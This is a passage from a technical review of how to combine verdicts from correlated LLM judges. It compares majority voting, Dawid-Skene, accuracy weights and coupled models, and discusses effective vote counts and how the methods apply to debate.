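| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points. With four models, all of the gain from Inverse Surprising Popularity must come from breaking ties better than at random. The version of Optimal Weight that fits the rates of agreement beat majority voting consistently, in 47 of 48 combinations of models and data sets. Ai and colleagues did not compare their rules with Dawid–Skene. The one-coin version of Dawid–Skene estimates the same accuracies from the same answers, so it would probably have scored about the same as Optimal Weight.

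Their rules do not solve shared mistakes, because an agent gains weight by agreeing with others, so two copies of one model would raise each other's weight. Ai and colleagues do allow for questions that differ in difficulty, using a model similar to GLAD. Under this model, the best rule is still a weighted vote with the same weights for every question, because difficulty scales all the agents' weights equally. But like GLAD, the model leaves out misconceptions that lead most agents to the same wrong answer.

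### Can better aggregation make up for dependence?

Kohli concludes that it cannot, reasoning that a panel with about 2.2 effective votes has no third independent opinion for any set of weights to extract. Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by known accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of simulated independent judges. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges' errors, the method investors use to spread risk over shares that rise and fall together. With an answer key, these weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, about 1.4 percentage points, but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

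This can be true even though the model with separate couplings from Balasubramanian and colleagues beat a majority vote by 8 to 10 points, because the effective number of votes doesn't capture all the information in the votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes what happens when we average the judges' standardised errors. In the theorem about judges that vote yes half the time, the pattern of agreement reveals the answer even though averaging the votes doesn't help.

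Kohli's conclusion holds when every pair of judges is equally correlated, the judges are equally accurate, and their dependence is the same whatever the true answer. By symmetry, the best rule is then a majority vote, perhaps with a different threshold if one answer is more common. Knowing about the dependence lowers the posterior confidence but does not improve the answers. The panel of nine was fairly close to this case. A second estimate of the effective number of votes, which does not assume equal correlations, was 2.16 on MNLI, close to the original 2.18. The judges' accuracies were also similar.

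Better weights can help when some judges depend on each other more than others do. In the example with judges A, B and C, A and B should get less weight because they often repeat each other's mistakes. This stops the rule from counting one opinion twice, though it doesn't create a third independent opinion. Separate couplings can help further when judges share mistakes more often for one true answer than for another.

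Kohli's data show signs of this second kind of unevenness. On MNLI, the judges' errors were more strongly correlated on contradictions than on neutral pairs. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where there was none, although only 16.5% of the pairs were contradictions. Part of this comes from the tendencies of individual judges, which Dawid–Skene can already represent. Kohli tested only Dawid–Skene and weighted votes, so it is unknown whether pairs of votes contain any further information. Kohli did not run CARE, but argues that it faces the same limit because judges from different families were almost as correlated as judges from the same family. This argument is weak, because a bias shared across families is exactly what CARE tries to model.

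A good test would be to fit the coupled model to the votes of Kohli's panel. AlphaNLI and RewardBench have only two options, so the existing method would work unchanged. If separate couplings brought no improvement even when estimated from labelled items, Kohli's reading would be much more convincing for panels of this kind.

A panel with few effective votes can also still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts had about 2.6 effective votes but did better than any of its members. In the AGORA experiments, the average panel of five correlated slightly better with human ratings than the best of the ten candidate judges did, at 0.568 against 0.566 on summaries and 0.729 against 0.704 on chatbot replies. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on three of four data sets, so the value of a panel seems to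 depend on the task and on how much better the best judge is than the others.

### Using these methods in a debate

The judges in these tests answered separately rather than debating, and each method was fitted to a single set of responses. In a debate, dependence between the agents grows as they read one another's answers, so couplings estimated from the first round would not describe the last one.

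Many debates also have only three solvers, too few to estimate any couplings from the answers alone. Separate couplings for each correct position are unnecessary when a question has two options in random order, because agents must then share mistakes equally often whichever position is correct. The couplings are therefore the same, and the best rule is a weighted vote.

The coupled model is more promising for reviewers' verdicts, because "right" and "wrong" mean the same thing from one question to the next, and reviewers may well share more mistakes on convincing wrong answers than on right ones. With five or more reviewers, the model could learn how much weaker unanimous approval is as evidence than the same number of independent approvals. It would need many marked answers, and several answers to the same question would not count as fully separate items.
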